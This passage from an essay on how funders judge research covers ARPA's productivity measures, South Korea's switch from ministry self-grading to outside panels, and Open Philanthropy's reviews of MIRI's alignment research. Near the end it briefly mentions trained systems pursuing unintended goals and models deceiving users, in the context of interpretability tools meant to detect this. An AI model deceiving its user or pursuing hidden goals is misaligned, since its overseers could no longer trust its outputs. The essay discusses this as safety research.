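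The five-year assumption is the weakest part of the calculation, since nobody can observe when industry would have acted alone. But the conclusion about energy efficiency doesn't depend heavily on it. If annual savings are roughly steady, the benefit is proportional to the assumed delay. A delay of two years instead of five would reduce the benefit from $30 billion to about $12 billion, and the programme would break even with a delay of about 14 months. It is harder to separate the effects of the research from those of government efficiency standards, which pushed manufacturers to adopt some of the same technology. The committee had better rules than the Hindsight teams, but it also had to divide credit between causes that worked together.

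### Whether different measures rank projects alike

A funder deciding on a renewal this year can't wait two decades for such a review. In the early 1970s the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the part of the Department of Defense that funds ambitious long-term research, wanted to know whether simple measures could help it evaluate university projects sooner. In *The Evaluation of Research Supported by a Mission-Oriented Agency*, Molander, Milton and Selwyn (1971) looked for measures that reflected ARPA's main goal of producing knowledge useful for defence. They found none that worked for individual projects, so they turned to measures of scientific productivity.

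Molander (1971) tested several of these in the study's second volume, using four years of data on 23 projects at a University of Illinois materials laboratory. He counted each project's publications, sometimes together with degrees awarded, and divided the total by the project's staff time or budget. The table shows how four of the projects ranked.

| Project | Papers per unit of staff time, using professors' recorded hours | The same, assuming professors worked half-time | Papers per dollar | Papers and degrees per dollar, with a doctorate worth three papers |
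|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 18 | 1st | 1st | 2nd | 1st |
| No. 10 | 6th | 16th | 11th | 17th |
| No. 8 | 18th | 20th | 14th | 2nd |
| No. 31 | 23rd | 23rd | 23rd | 22nd |

The rankings were similar overall. The correlation between the two versions of papers per unit of staff time was 0.83, and their correlations with papers per dollar were 0.84 and 0.79. The best and worst projects were much the same on each measure, but some of those in between moved a long way. Project 8 did poorly on papers but extremely well on training researchers. Project 10 fell ten places when the assumption about how professors spent their time was changed.

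This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measures all use the same count of publications and would tend to agree even if that count had nothing to do with quality. Molander also tried weighting papers by citations, which barely changed the ranking (a correlation of 0.97 across 20 projects). But his weights ran only from 1 to 5, and a paper with 158 citations received the same weight as one from the same year with 15, so the weighting left out most of the information in the citations. Molander acknowledged that a wider range of weights would probably have produced less agreement.

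He had no independent judgement of quality to check the rankings against. As a crude substitute, he used later changes in the budgets of 12 laboratories, which did not correlate with any of the productivity measures.

An earlier study by the consulting firm Abt Associates did have an independent check. According to Molander and colleagues, it compared citation-based measures of ten completed physics projects with the opinions of expert judges. A simple count of citations correlated at 0.96 with a much more elaborate measure of how other researchers had used the results, but neither measure correlated significantly with the judges' ratings of the finished work. Those ratings correlated at 0.60 with the ratings a different group of judges had given the original proposals.

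With ten projects, the study could easily have missed a moderate link between citations and quality. Abt Associates also recognised that the two groups of judges may have agreed partly because both knew the researchers' reputations. Even so, the results show that closely related measures can agree with each other but be poor guides to whether experts would rate the work highly. Molander and colleagues advised ARPA to use publication measures only to choose which projects experts should examine more closely, and never as the sole basis for a funding decision.

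## South Korea's move from ministry self-evaluation to outside panels

Hindsight and TRACES were one-off studies, but South Korea made self-assessment a routine part of its national budget. From 2005, ministries graded their own spending programmes and a central ministry checked the grades. In January 2026 the government announced that panels of mostly outside experts would do the grading instead. By May, the share of programmes with a failing grade had more than doubled.

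A programme is a line in a ministry's budget, such as a fund for battery research, and may pay for hundreds of research projects, which are evaluated separately. The ministries graded their own programmes, while expert panels graded the researchers' projects. English-language news reports often call both "projects", which can give the impression that Korean researchers graded their own work.

### How ministries graded their programmes

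K-Developedia's *Performance Evaluation on Government Expenditure Programs in Korea* describes the original system. Each year, ministries scored a third of their programmes on a 100-point scale, with 20 points for planning, 30 for management and 50 for results. The ministries' committees included some outside experts. The finance ministry then checked the results with its own experts and set the final scores. A programme that scored below 70 could lose up to 10% of its budget.

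The finance ministry's final scores averaged 25.6 points below the ministries' own in 2005, 26.8 below in 2006 and 24.6 below in 2007. The published average for 2005 was 60.1. If that refers to the final scores, ministries had given themselves about 86, or "good", and the finance ministry lowered this to "unsatisfactory". Most of the gap came from the marks for results.

The gap doesn't show who was right, since the finance ministry had its own interest in finding programmes to cut. But it was stable, so for those three years a reader could have subtracted 25 points from a ministry's score and got close to the final score on average. This correction only works while ministries keep inflating their scores by the same amount, and it stopped being safe in 2008, when the share of programmes rated "fair" or better fell from 94.7% to 73.2%. Two researchers whom K-Developedia cites suspected that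 the finance ministry had told the other ministries to be stricter.

The scores also had little visible effect on budgets. For 2008 the National Assembly gave two "unsatisfactory" programmes more money than the government had requested, and gave 11 "very good" ones less.

In 2016 the finance ministry extended the evaluation to all programmes every year and introduced quotas. Programmes rated unsatisfactory had to make up more than 15% of each ministry's budget under evaluation, and those rated satisfactory less than 20%. The quotas were based on budget because ministries had previously failed many small programmes and protected the large ones. Ministries also learned to nominate programmes whose budgets could not be cut.

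Research programmes went through a similar process, in which the science ministry did the checking. Park, Sim and Cha (2022), in *A Study on the Improvement of National R&D Project Performance Evaluation*, report that the number of grades fell from five to three in 2021. They also found little connection between the evaluations of programmes and those of the projects inside them, so a programme could be rated weak even if its projects were rated successful.

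### Who awarded the 98% success rate

In December 2021 Prime Minister Kim Boo-kyum told a meeting of ministers that national research and development (R&D) had a success rate of 98%. According to Son (2021), in *Prime Minister Kim*, he asked whether the rate was so high because only easy research was funded. Son gives no source for the 98%, but earlier figures are also high. Hwang, Jun and colleagues (2017), in a case study of South Korea's policy on high-risk research, cite 98.5% for 2009 and 88.0% for 2012. The actual success rate probably didn't fall by ten points in three years, so the two figures may be based on different definitions or different projects.

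The National R&D Innovation Act (*국가연구개발혁신법*, 2026) requires the funding ministry to appoint a panel of experts for the final evaluation and to exclude anyone with a direct interest in the project. Ministries also used evaluation committees under the earlier rules. Researchers therefore did not award these grades, and the 98% came mostly from external review.

Research teams had a lot of influence over what the outside panels measured. An applicant submits a research plan, which the ministry and the research institution write into an agreement. The two sides can agree to change the goals later. A panel that compares results with these goals may correctly report success even if the goals were trivial. Lee, Kil and Jeon (2013), in *Improved Solutions for Honorable Failure Policy on National R&D Projects*, counted only 111 projects in 2010 that ended in penalties for poor results or abandonment,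 about 0.3% of the total. They attribute this to low targets, lenient grading and researchers' reluctance to admit failure.

The figures for commercial use are much lower. In *70% of Large Corporations' R&D Projects Funded by Taxpayer Money Fail*, Moon reports industry ministry data on whether projects led to sales, lower costs or technology transfer to another organisation. In 2018, 53.2% of all the ministry's projects did so, but only 28.1% of those led by large companies. That year, 90.0% of the large companies' projects received a final grade of "moderate" or better, which the ministry took as a sign of fairly high commercial potential.

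These figures limit how informative a good grade could have been. If they describe the same 1,000 projects, and all 281 that reached commercial use had a good grade, then so did 619 of the other 719, or 86%. The likelihood ratio of a good grade would be 1 divided by 0.86, or about 1.16, and any other distribution of the grades would make it lower. A bad grade could still be strong evidence against a project, but only one project in ten received one.

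The contrast shows that "success" in the official statistics was a poor guide to whether anyone used the results. It does not prove that the panels misjudged the projects, because commercial use is a harsh test for some research and large companies tend to take on riskier projects than small ones.

### Why penalties favour safe targets

Under the rules that Lee and colleagues studied, a team whose results were "extremely poor" could be barred from government research for three years and made to return up to a year's funding. A team that abandoned a project without good reason could be made to return all of it. Panels knew about these penalties, which may have made them reluctant to fail anyone.

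To illustrate the effect on targets, suppose a team can promise a modest result or an ambitious one. If it meets its target with probability $p$, gains $v$ from doing so and loses $L$ from missing it, its average payoff is $pv - (1-p)L$.

| | Modest target | Ambitious target |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of meeting the target | 95% | 40% |
| Value to the team of meeting it | 1 | 3 |
| Average payoff with no penalty | 0.95 | 1.20 |
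| Average payoff with a penalty of 1 for missing it | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Without a penalty for failure, the team does better with the ambitious target. Once the penalty exceeds about 0.45, less than half of what the team gains from a modest success, the modest target is better. If the penalty is 1 but a panel may excuse a failure, the ambitious target is worthwhile only if the team thinks there is at least a 55% chance that the panel would excuse it.

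Removing penalties for failure isn't always enough to make a team choose an ambitious target. If the ministry records every met target simply as a "success", meeting the ambitious target may be worth no more to the team than meeting the modest one. The ambitious target's average payoff is then 0.40, and the team will choose the modest target even without a penalty for failure.

There is less direct evidence that Korean researchers behaved this way than the frequent complaints suggest. Lee and colleagues listed large differences between ministries' penalties but did not test whether teams set easier targets where the penalties were harsher. In 2025, the national audit office also blamed low targets, along with formalistic evaluations, for a decade of weak research outcomes, according to Asia Economy's *Audit Board's Two-Year Probe Following Yoon's 'R&D Cartel' Criticism*. It recommended rewarding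 the failures that come with harder targets.

### Excusing honest failure

By 2012, South Korean ministries could waive penalties for a failed project if the team had worked diligently. Lee and colleagues found that the ministries applied this policy very differently. The industry ministry of the time used the final score, so a project with 60 to 69 points out of 100 counted as "diligent" and one below 60 as negligent. Other ministries first declared the project a failure, then examined evidence such as laboratory notebooks. Some waived the whole penalty, while the agency for small businesses still barred a diligent team for a year.

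A researcher choosing a target therefore couldn't be sure of being excused for missing it. A careless team could also abuse the policy by preparing the right paperwork, and ministries had no good way to spot people who failed repeatedly. Lee and colleagues recommended full waivers, clearer criteria and a database of failed projects. They found no equivalent policy in the United States or the main European countries, where a disappointing result could end a project's funding but brought no further penalty unless there was misconduct.

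In August 2013 the government issued guidelines for "high-risk, high-return" research. At least half of the marks for selecting a project had to reflect how challenging and creative it was. Diligent teams that missed their goals would not be penalised and would get another chance. Ministries planned to spend 581.9 billion won on such programmes in 2014, but Hwang and colleagues report that only 200.6 billion won went ahead. In 2015 the ministries carried out about 73% of what they had planned.

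Labelling a project high-risk did not always change much about how it was run. When Hwang and colleagues surveyed 12 organisations in 2016, half said the project they were promoting did not match the definition of high-risk research. Two thirds disagreed that they had dropped mid-term evaluations, which the guidelines called unnecessary.

### What the outside panels found in 2026

The January 2026 reform concerned government programmes in general. Asia Economy's *Ending "Self-Evaluation"* reports that about 150 outside experts in 15 fields would take part. One official criticised the old system because the ministries, "who possess the most information", had assessed themselves. Under the reform, ministries would still provide that information by explaining their programmes, and they would help to form the panels, but the outside experts would have the main say.

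The experts could recommend that a programme continue normally, improve, lose funding, or either close or merge with another. A poor result would in principle lead to a budget cut, and the government would have to publish its reasons if it didn't follow the recommendation. Officials said they had not set a savings target in advance.

Asia Economy's *One in Three Government-Funded Projects Marked for Reduction or Abolishment* reports the results from May. Of 2,487 programmes, the panels marked 901 (36.2%) for cuts, closure or merger and 1,497 (60.2%) for improvement. The remaining 89 (3.6%) passed without either. Over the previous five years, ministries had rated an average of 15.8% of programmes as substandard.

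The old figure of 15.8% is close to the 15% quota from 2016. If a similar rule was still in force, the old figure mostly reflects how many failures ministries had to report, rather than how many they believed they had. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the quota applied to budgets and the 15.8% seems to be a share of programmes. Still, the jump to 36.2% may have come partly from removing a quota that ministries had no reason to exceed.

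The categories also changed. A panel can recommend merging two good programmes because they overlap, and that recommendation now counts towards the 36.2%. A finding that 96.4% of programmes need at least some improvement is about as uninformative as a 98% success rate.

The panels also faced pressure to find savings. The government may not have set a savings target in January, but everyone involved knew that harsh grades would save money. Woo Sukjin, the economist who led the evaluation, said the team had aimed for objectivity, but he also said that cutting existing programmes was "essential to gain public approval" while overall spending was growing. After the results, the budget ministry required a cut of at least 15% to every programme marked for reduction, and estimated total savings of up to 7.7 trillion won.

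The experts also had limited time. Even with only one reader per programme, each of the 150 experts would have had about 17 of the 2,487 programmes to judge in less than four months. With three readers per programme, each would have had about 50.

The panels may still have been right. The old grades were probably too generous, given the finance ministry's earlier corrections and the ministries' efforts to protect their budgets. But the 36.2% rate doesn't show whether the panels chose the right programmes, because choosing 901 by lottery would have produced the same rate. To test the panels' accuracy, the government could give a sample of programmes to two separate panels, as NeurIPS did with papers, or check whether the programmes that failed review go on to do worse than the others. The second test would be difficult because the budget cuts will affect how the programmes perform. The reform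 allows evaluators to follow some large or complex programmes for two or three years, which might provide better evidence.

The results for science are even harder to interpret. The panels flagged science, technology and communications programmes with a combined budget of 3.37 trillion won, the fifth-largest total of any sector. The planned cuts are smaller than that. Asia Economy does not give the number of science programmes that failed or the sector's total budget under evaluation, so there is no failure rate to compare with the 36.2%. The sector total also isn't a total for research, since other ministries fund research too.

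Few of the ministries' objections appear in the public account. A budget official acknowledged "difficulties faced by ministries and the evaluation team" and promised to revise the guidelines, without saying what the difficulties were. Under the earlier systems, officials had found that common criteria didn't suit programmes whose results were hard to measure. Outside panels are likely to have the same problem, especially when they judge research.

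### Rewarding excellent projects instead of grading all of them

The government took a gentler approach to individual research projects. Money Today's *Get rid of what's unnecessary* describes an August 2026 plan to stop giving every project a grade or score. Panels would instead select excellent projects, whose teams could receive follow-up funding or a government award. A project that missed its goals could still qualify if its trial and error had produced outstanding data or knowledge. The science ministry planned to settle the details by October and apply the system from 2027.

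Penalties would remain for "inappropriate" projects, meaning those with misconduct, broken agreements or violations of the law. The Act still allows penalties when both the process and the results are extremely poor, so a diligent team with bad results should be safe. In the invented example, the plan makes missing an ambitious target less damaging and meeting one more valuable, so it should encourage harder targets if researchers trust the panels to recognise a good failure.

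Identifying the best projects is difficult, since conference and grant reviewers have had more trouble ranking strong work than spotting weak work. If the ministry graded only the top projects and penalised only misconduct or negligence, it would ask panels to make the judgement they find hardest and would lose most of their information about mediocre projects.

The plan also makes it easier for teams to change their goals during a project. This is sensible in a fast-moving field, where a two-year-old goal may no longer be worth pursuing. But it also lets a team replace a target it expects to miss, which makes a claim to have met the goals even less informative. A funder who allows such changes needs to keep a record of the original goals and the reason for each change, so that reviewers can tell whether the team was responding to new evidence or choosing an easier goal.

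## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and its reviewers, 2016 to 2024

South Korea's outside experts had less than four months to judge nearly 2,500 programmes. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving, put far more effort into judging five results from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on AI alignment. MIRI predicted what the reviewers would think, and its leaders later publicly judged some of their own research harshly.

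Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders started the institute in 2000. They wanted to create AI more intelligent than people as quickly as possible, and assumed it would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was wrong, and from about 2003 the institute worked on making such systems safe. In 2013 it took its present name and made technical research its main activity.

MIRI's research agenda, Agent Foundations, aimed to work out what good reasoning and decision-making look like in principle, regardless of how much computing power they would need. For example, MIRI asked how a program should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't had time to prove, and when a program can trust a new version of itself. MIRI thought that developers who couldn't answer such questions would not understand how their systems reasoned, and so would struggle to make powerful ones safe.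 It did not expect anyone to build an AI directly from the answers.

### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work hard to assess, because MIRI was outside mainstream academia and few people clearly had the background to judge it. It asked MIRI for five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. It also asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what additional hires would contribute. Older work might also have involved Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's own advisers. MIRI chose the five results within these limits, so they were not simply its best work.

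The funder had four technical advisers, all AI researchers: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI developer Anthropic. Two of them reviewed each of the four results that MIRI had written up. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student were the outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, the funder's programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions. The fifth result, logical induction, had no outside review because MIRI had not written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Dewey and Christiano based their review of it on a presentation.

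Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on Agent Foundations. It also concluded, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

The funder summed up the advisers' discussion by comparing the reviewed work to one to three years' output from "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student". The advisers thought a supervised student would produce substantially more. This was a harsh verdict on an institute that spent $1.65 million in 2015, but it covered only the reviewed results, and MIRI released ten papers on its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016.

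Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It recommended $500,000 instead, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant up to then. Open Philanthropy made the grant for several reasons other than approval of the research, including the chance that it had misjudged the work, MIRI's early writing about the alignment problem, and the time that MIRI's staff had spent on the review. It thought one could make a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

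### What the reviewers wrote

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows that the reviewers often judged the difficulty of a result separately from its usefulness. The most favourable review was of a paper on theorem proving. Suppose a program may replace itself with a new version only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. The new version must be able to check its own successor, and so on. Gödel's incompleteness theorems make this difficult, because a consistent logical system of any real power can't prove its own consistency. The paper's software avoids the problem for any fixed number of layers by making a stronger mathematical assumption for each extra layer.

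The outside reviewer called this an important milestone and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The two advisers who read the paper also thought well of it, although both said they weren't well qualified to judge its technical merit. But neither expected practical AI systems to have the problem it solved. One rated it about as promising as other safety research, and the other rated it lower.

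Reviewers of a paper on learning from delayed results disagreed about how hard the work was. One thought any competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. Another thought a postdoctoral researcher or junior professor would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct argument. Both thought the work had little significance.

### MIRI's predictions

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, sent the Open Philanthropy Project his predictions before the reviews began. He divided possible reactions into "good", "meh" and "bad". He published the predictions with his replies to the reviewers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016).

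| Result | Soares's chance of a "good" outside review | How reviewers received it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal predictors (an unfinished draft) | 25% | Very mixed |
| Inductive coherence (probabilities that respect logic) | 20% | Two outside reviewers, neither much impressed |
| Theorem proving | 10% | One outside reviewer, warm |
| Learning from delayed results | 8% | Two outside reviewers, both critical |
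| Logical induction | No forecast | No outside review |

If the four forecasts were independent, they implied about a 50% chance that at least one paper would get a good outside review. One such review was therefore not surprising, but Soares had expected it for a different paper. He correctly predicted that the paper on delayed results would do worst. Four papers are far too few to measure how well he could rank MIRI's work. The theorem-proving paper also had only one outside reviewer, because the funder struggled to find anyone qualified.

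The written predictions were more accurate than the table suggests. Soares expected most outside readers of the inductive coherence paper to say that the mathematics was correct but that they couldn't see why it mattered, which is close to what they wrote. He also foresaw the complaint that the paper on delayed results ignored standard simplifications.

Soares said he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the paper's result incorrect. One outside reviewer found several problems in the proofs and could not confirm that the result was valid, but suspected the proof could be fixed. Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and a co-author posted clarifications. Soares had predicted the reviewers' tastes well but did not foresee the weaknesses in MIRI's own proofs.

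### Would good work have impressed them?

MIRI also warned the funder that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If this was right, the review could show very little about progress. Suppose a reviewer would be unimpressed 80% of the time if MIRI had made substantial progress and 90% of the time if it hadn't. An unimpressed reviewer would then give a likelihood ratio of 0.89, which should lower a 50% belief in MIRI's progress only to 47%. An impressed reviewer would give a ratio of 2, which should raise the same belief to 67%.

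Correctly predicting lukewarm reviews doesn't help MIRI's case much either, because a group that had achieved nothing could make the same prediction and be right.

The argument applies to only part of the review, because a mathematician can find a gap in a proof without sharing MIRI's motives. Soares also expected the funder's advisers to understand the work better than outsiders would, so their opinions were a fairer test. He gave a 45% chance that they would see the inductive coherence paper as good progress by MIRI's own standards, and a 50% chance for the theorem-proving paper. One adviser called the theorem-proving paper a meaningful step forward, assuming that the problem was real. The funder published only one adviser's review of the inductive coherence paper. That adviser thought the paper did little for safety, but considered it "very possible" that this was a misjudgement.

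At least one outside reviewer seems to have misunderstood a paper. The reviewer asked why the paper on delayed results did not use a simple standard algorithm, and Soares replied that the paper contains an example built to show that this algorithm fails. Another reviewer had read the same part and wasn't convinced by its argument, so more time might not have settled the matter.

Dewey returned to the question in 2017 and concluded that poor communication was probably not the main problem. The reviewers had generally described the papers' aims accurately, and some had praised the theorem-proving paper, which they would have been less likely to do if they had simply disliked MIRI's style. Academics had also taken up some of MIRI's other topics, such as how to build an AI that lets people correct it. But Dewey believed MIRI had made a significant advance in decision theory that few philosophers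 had noticed, so he accepted that specialists could overlook its good work.

The choice of advisers might have biased the review. Critics of the process pointed out that all four worked in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it, so they could share a blind spot. Christiano, who had thought about the relevant topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. This could mean that the others understood too little, or that people who spend years on a topic come to value it more, and Li's study of NIH reviewers found both effects.

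Before the reviews, MIRI's Yudkowsky wrote that useful ideas in AI safety would probably have very simple cores, which would seem obvious to any reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years. He took hard-looking mathematics as a sign that MIRI was still looking for the right idea. Some discoveries do fit this description. But on this view neither a dismissive review nor an impressive proof is strong evidence, so the main evidence of progress is the researchers' own sense of understanding.

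Soares also made an argument that was easier to check. He agreed that the papers on inductive coherence and delayed results were not compelling on their own, but he thought they mattered because each met a reasonable standard for mathematical guesswork, and the obvious methods for meeting the two standards didn't work together. MIRI's next result met both standards.

### Logical induction

Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. One of the outside reviewers of the inductive coherence paper illustrated the problem it addresses with the digits of π. Nobody knows the $10^{100}$th digit, so it seems sensible to give each possibility about a 10% chance. But standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The digit follows from the definition of π, so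 the theory gives "this digit is 7" a probability of either 0 or 1.

The algorithm works like a betting market. It sets a price between 0 and 1 for each statement, and a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true. Computer programs act as traders, and another program gradually proves theorems. The algorithm sets prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money.

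Suppose the algorithm kept pricing "this digit is 7" at 0.30 for one distant digit of π after another. A trader could sell a share each time, pay out about one time in ten, and make money forever, so the price must move towards 0.10. Or suppose the prices of the ten possibilities for one digit added up to 1.20. A trader could sell a share in each, collect 1.20 and pay out exactly 1. Ruling out both kinds of profit forces the prices to follow statistical patterns and the rules of logic, which were the separate aims of the two earlier papers.

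These guarantees apply only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. The theory attracted attention quickly, and MIRI could point donors to discussions of it on two mathematics blogs in autumn 2016. But someone could admire logical induction and still doubt that a theory of ideal reasoning would help make real AI systems safe.

### One admirer against a panel

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a further grant of $3.75 million to MIRI over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. A large part of the reason was a very positive review of logical induction by one machine-learning researcher. The funder did not name the researcher, but said they were interested in AI safety and the field regarded their work as outstanding. It had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical research.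 It had also made more grants in the area since 2016, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement.

This review did not directly contradict the 2016 panel. None of the panel's outside reviewers had seen logical induction, which MIRI considered more impressive than its older work. The new review mainly improved the evidence about the work's technical quality, whereas the advisers had most consistently doubted its relevance. Open Philanthropy said it was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions.

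Praise from one researcher is weaker evidence if the funder would have responded to praise from any of several. Suppose a leading researcher has a 40% chance of being enthusiastic about a major advance and a 10% chance for an ordinary result. An enthusiastic review from one researcher chosen in advance then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If five such researchers review the work independently and the funder learns only that at least one was enthusiastic, the chances become 92% and 41%, and the ratio falls to about 2.3. Open Philanthropy did not say how many leading researchers it had consulted, so the actual ratio is hard to judge.

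Even so, simply averaging the new review with the old ones would have been a mistake. Open Philanthropy now saw much stronger support for the claim that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, which could be true even if most experts were unimpressed. Project Hindsight found that researchers' peers had disagreed strongly about some contributions that later proved important. A funder willing to back unlikely successes can reasonably give one well-informed enthusiast more weight than several lukewarm reviewers.

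Dewey had estimated in July 2017 that if Agent Foundations research reached maturity and there was little other alignment research, it would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI. Allowing for other research, he lowered this to about 10%. He knew of no case where a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. He thought it more promising to train systems on human examples and feedback, so that they reasoned in ways people would approve of. But he respected MIRI's researchers and thought that a 10% chance justified supporting some of the work, partly because few others would fund it. He was ambivalent about paying for it to expand.

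Soares replied that Bayes, Turing and Shannon had produced basic theory that later engineers relied on. These examples show that such theory can be useful, but not how often attempts to produce it succeed. Dewey already agreed that basic science had an outstanding record, but he doubted that MIRI's version would apply to the AI people were likely to build.

The larger problem with the 2017 decision was that much of the money supported research the reviewer had not assessed. MIRI (2017) announced that it was starting to explore new directions alongside Agent Foundations, and these became its largest focus. The admired review was still evidence about what MIRI's people could do.

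### Three years of mostly unpublished research

In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) described the new programme in general terms. Its researchers wrote software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, to test their ideas. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network step by step to reduce its errors. MIRI wanted a method that was as widely applicable but produced results people could understand and direct.

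Soares also announced that MIRI would keep most of its new results private unless it specifically decided to release them. He worried that a good theory of alignment might also help others build more powerful AI. Researchers had told him they thought more freely in private, and writing for outsiders took time from research. He expected the policy to have serious drawbacks, and said that prospective donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved their money.

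Soares called the goal "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a subject without talking nonsense. At ten, for example, he had been confused about how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and modern mathematics later cleared this up for him. Deconfusion is a reasonable aim for early theoretical work but a poor basis for a progress report, because people can feel less confused and still be wrong. Research on self-rating suggests that people judge themselves least accurately when feedback is slow and ambiguous. Soares acknowledged that, for the moment, concrete demonstrations gave only weak support to MIRI's claims of progress, but he was confident enough to write that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

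A year later MIRI (2019) quoted Soares as saying that progress had been "slower than expected" but that he had "a sense of steady progress". He said he felt less confused each week. He was disappointed not to have more exciting results yet, but expected some "reasonably soon".

In December 2020 MIRI (2020) reported that the project had "largely failed". Soares meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether the cause was their own mistakes, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. They had also come to think they were moving too slowly, given how soon very capable AI might arrive. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the work.

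The admission is strong evidence because MIRI had little to gain from it. MIRI also postponed its usual winter fundraiser until it had firmer plans. But outsiders had seen so little of the research that they couldn't tell which of Soares's three explanations for the failure was right, so another group could easily repeat the same mistakes.

### What donors could have known

Open Philanthropy increased its support during the institute's private research. It recommended $2.65 million in February 2019, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), a grant record from Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy recommended $7.7 million in 2020.

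| Year | Amount recommended | Main basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $0.5 million | Several considerations, despite doubts about the research |
| 2017 | $3.75 million | A positive review of logical induction |
| 2019 | $2.65 million | Combined judgement of a committee |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | Combined judgement of a committee |

More than half of this $14.6 million was granted in the year MIRI gave up on its main project. In 2016 the funder had said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support after two or three years without a stronger case that the research was valuable. It had kept the option of counting other kinds of benefit, and in 2019 and 2020 it said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. Even so, the grants grew while outsiders could see less of the research.

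Donors could check some of MIRI's promises. In 2017 it planned to hire about ten researchers in two years. By December 2019 it had added eight, and a ninth was due to start in February. In 2018 MIRI told donors to expect a paper on "inner alignment", the problem that a trained system may pursue a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. The paper appeared in 2019 under another title and prompted much discussion. Soares had promised a paper on self-trusting programs, but MIRI did not include it in its lists of highlights for 2019 or 2020. These results indicated how well the institute was running but showed little about whether its private research was working.

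The 2019 report was more useful than its tone suggests. The phrase "steady progress" deserved little weight, because researchers who feel they understand more each week will say so whether or not they are close to a result. But the same passage showed that, after about two years, the project had not produced the results its leader had expected. A careful donor could have lowered their estimate on that basis. Still, outsiders could hardly have predicted that the leaders would give up within a year, since Soares apparently did not.

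Outsiders can review research that is kept private. In 2016 MIRI showed logical induction to Dewey and Christiano in confidence. A funder could have asked for the same arrangement in 2019, or asked Soares to write down which results he expected by the end of 2020. Either would have given donors better evidence of progress than the researchers' feeling that they were less confused.

### From research to policy

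MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans and supporting smaller research projects. In early 2024 its new chief executive announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. The institute now wanted an international agreement between governments to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and in 2023 the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it had expected.

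One staff member added a dissenting note to the announcement of the change, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and that technical work could support regulation. Some outside readers praised the institute for changing its mind. Others expected it to have little political influence and to discourage people from doing technical research.

### The 2016 judgements in 2026

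The advisers' warning about deep learning has held up best. Halfway through their 20-year period, the most capable AI systems all use deep learning. Developers train these systems on human examples and feedback, broadly the direction Dewey preferred in 2017, and did not build them from theories like logical induction. MIRI's critics see this as confirmation that Agent Foundations was a poor investment, because the people who might have used it were building other kinds of systems.

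MIRI can accept nearly all of these facts and draw a different conclusion. In 2016 Soares agreed with the advisers that the first very capable systems would probably lack a principled theory, but disagreed about how dangerous that would be. If he was right, the success of deep learning shows that AI has developed along the more dangerous route, and the missing theory is part of the reason for alarm. Current systems can't settle the dispute, which is about systems more capable than people. The spread of training on human feedback doesn't settle it either, because a method can be popular and useful today without being safe enough later.

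The judgement that MIRI had made limited progress also looks reasonable. In its 2024 announcement, MIRI itself said that the field had made little progress compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI". But MIRI was judging the whole field, and by a much higher standard than the reviewers used. The failure announced in 2020 supports the reviewers only indirectly, because they had never assessed that programme. The outside reviewers had also not seen logical induction, which remains the best counterexample to their low opinion of MIRI's technical output.

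Some of Open Philanthropy's other reasons for the first grant may have held up better than its hopes for the research. It had credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early and with benefits that were hard to predict. By 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies had signed a statement calling extinction from AI a global priority, and MIRI's chief executive had been invited to take part in a US Senate forum. Nobody can say how much of this would have happened without MIRI. Open Philanthropy had also worried in 2016 that MIRI's undiplomatic style was putting mainstream researchers off the subject, and that harm is just as hard to measure.

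## Sparse autoencoders in interpretability research

Researchers on sparse autoencoders were much more open about their work than MIRI had been. From 2023 they published measurements of their progress, and Google DeepMind released trained autoencoders that anyone could test. In early 2025 several groups found that the method usually performed worse than much simpler ones.

Sparse autoencoders are a tool for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. Alignment researchers hoped to use them to detect problems such as a model deceiving its user, even if its answers showed no sign of it.

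### How the method works

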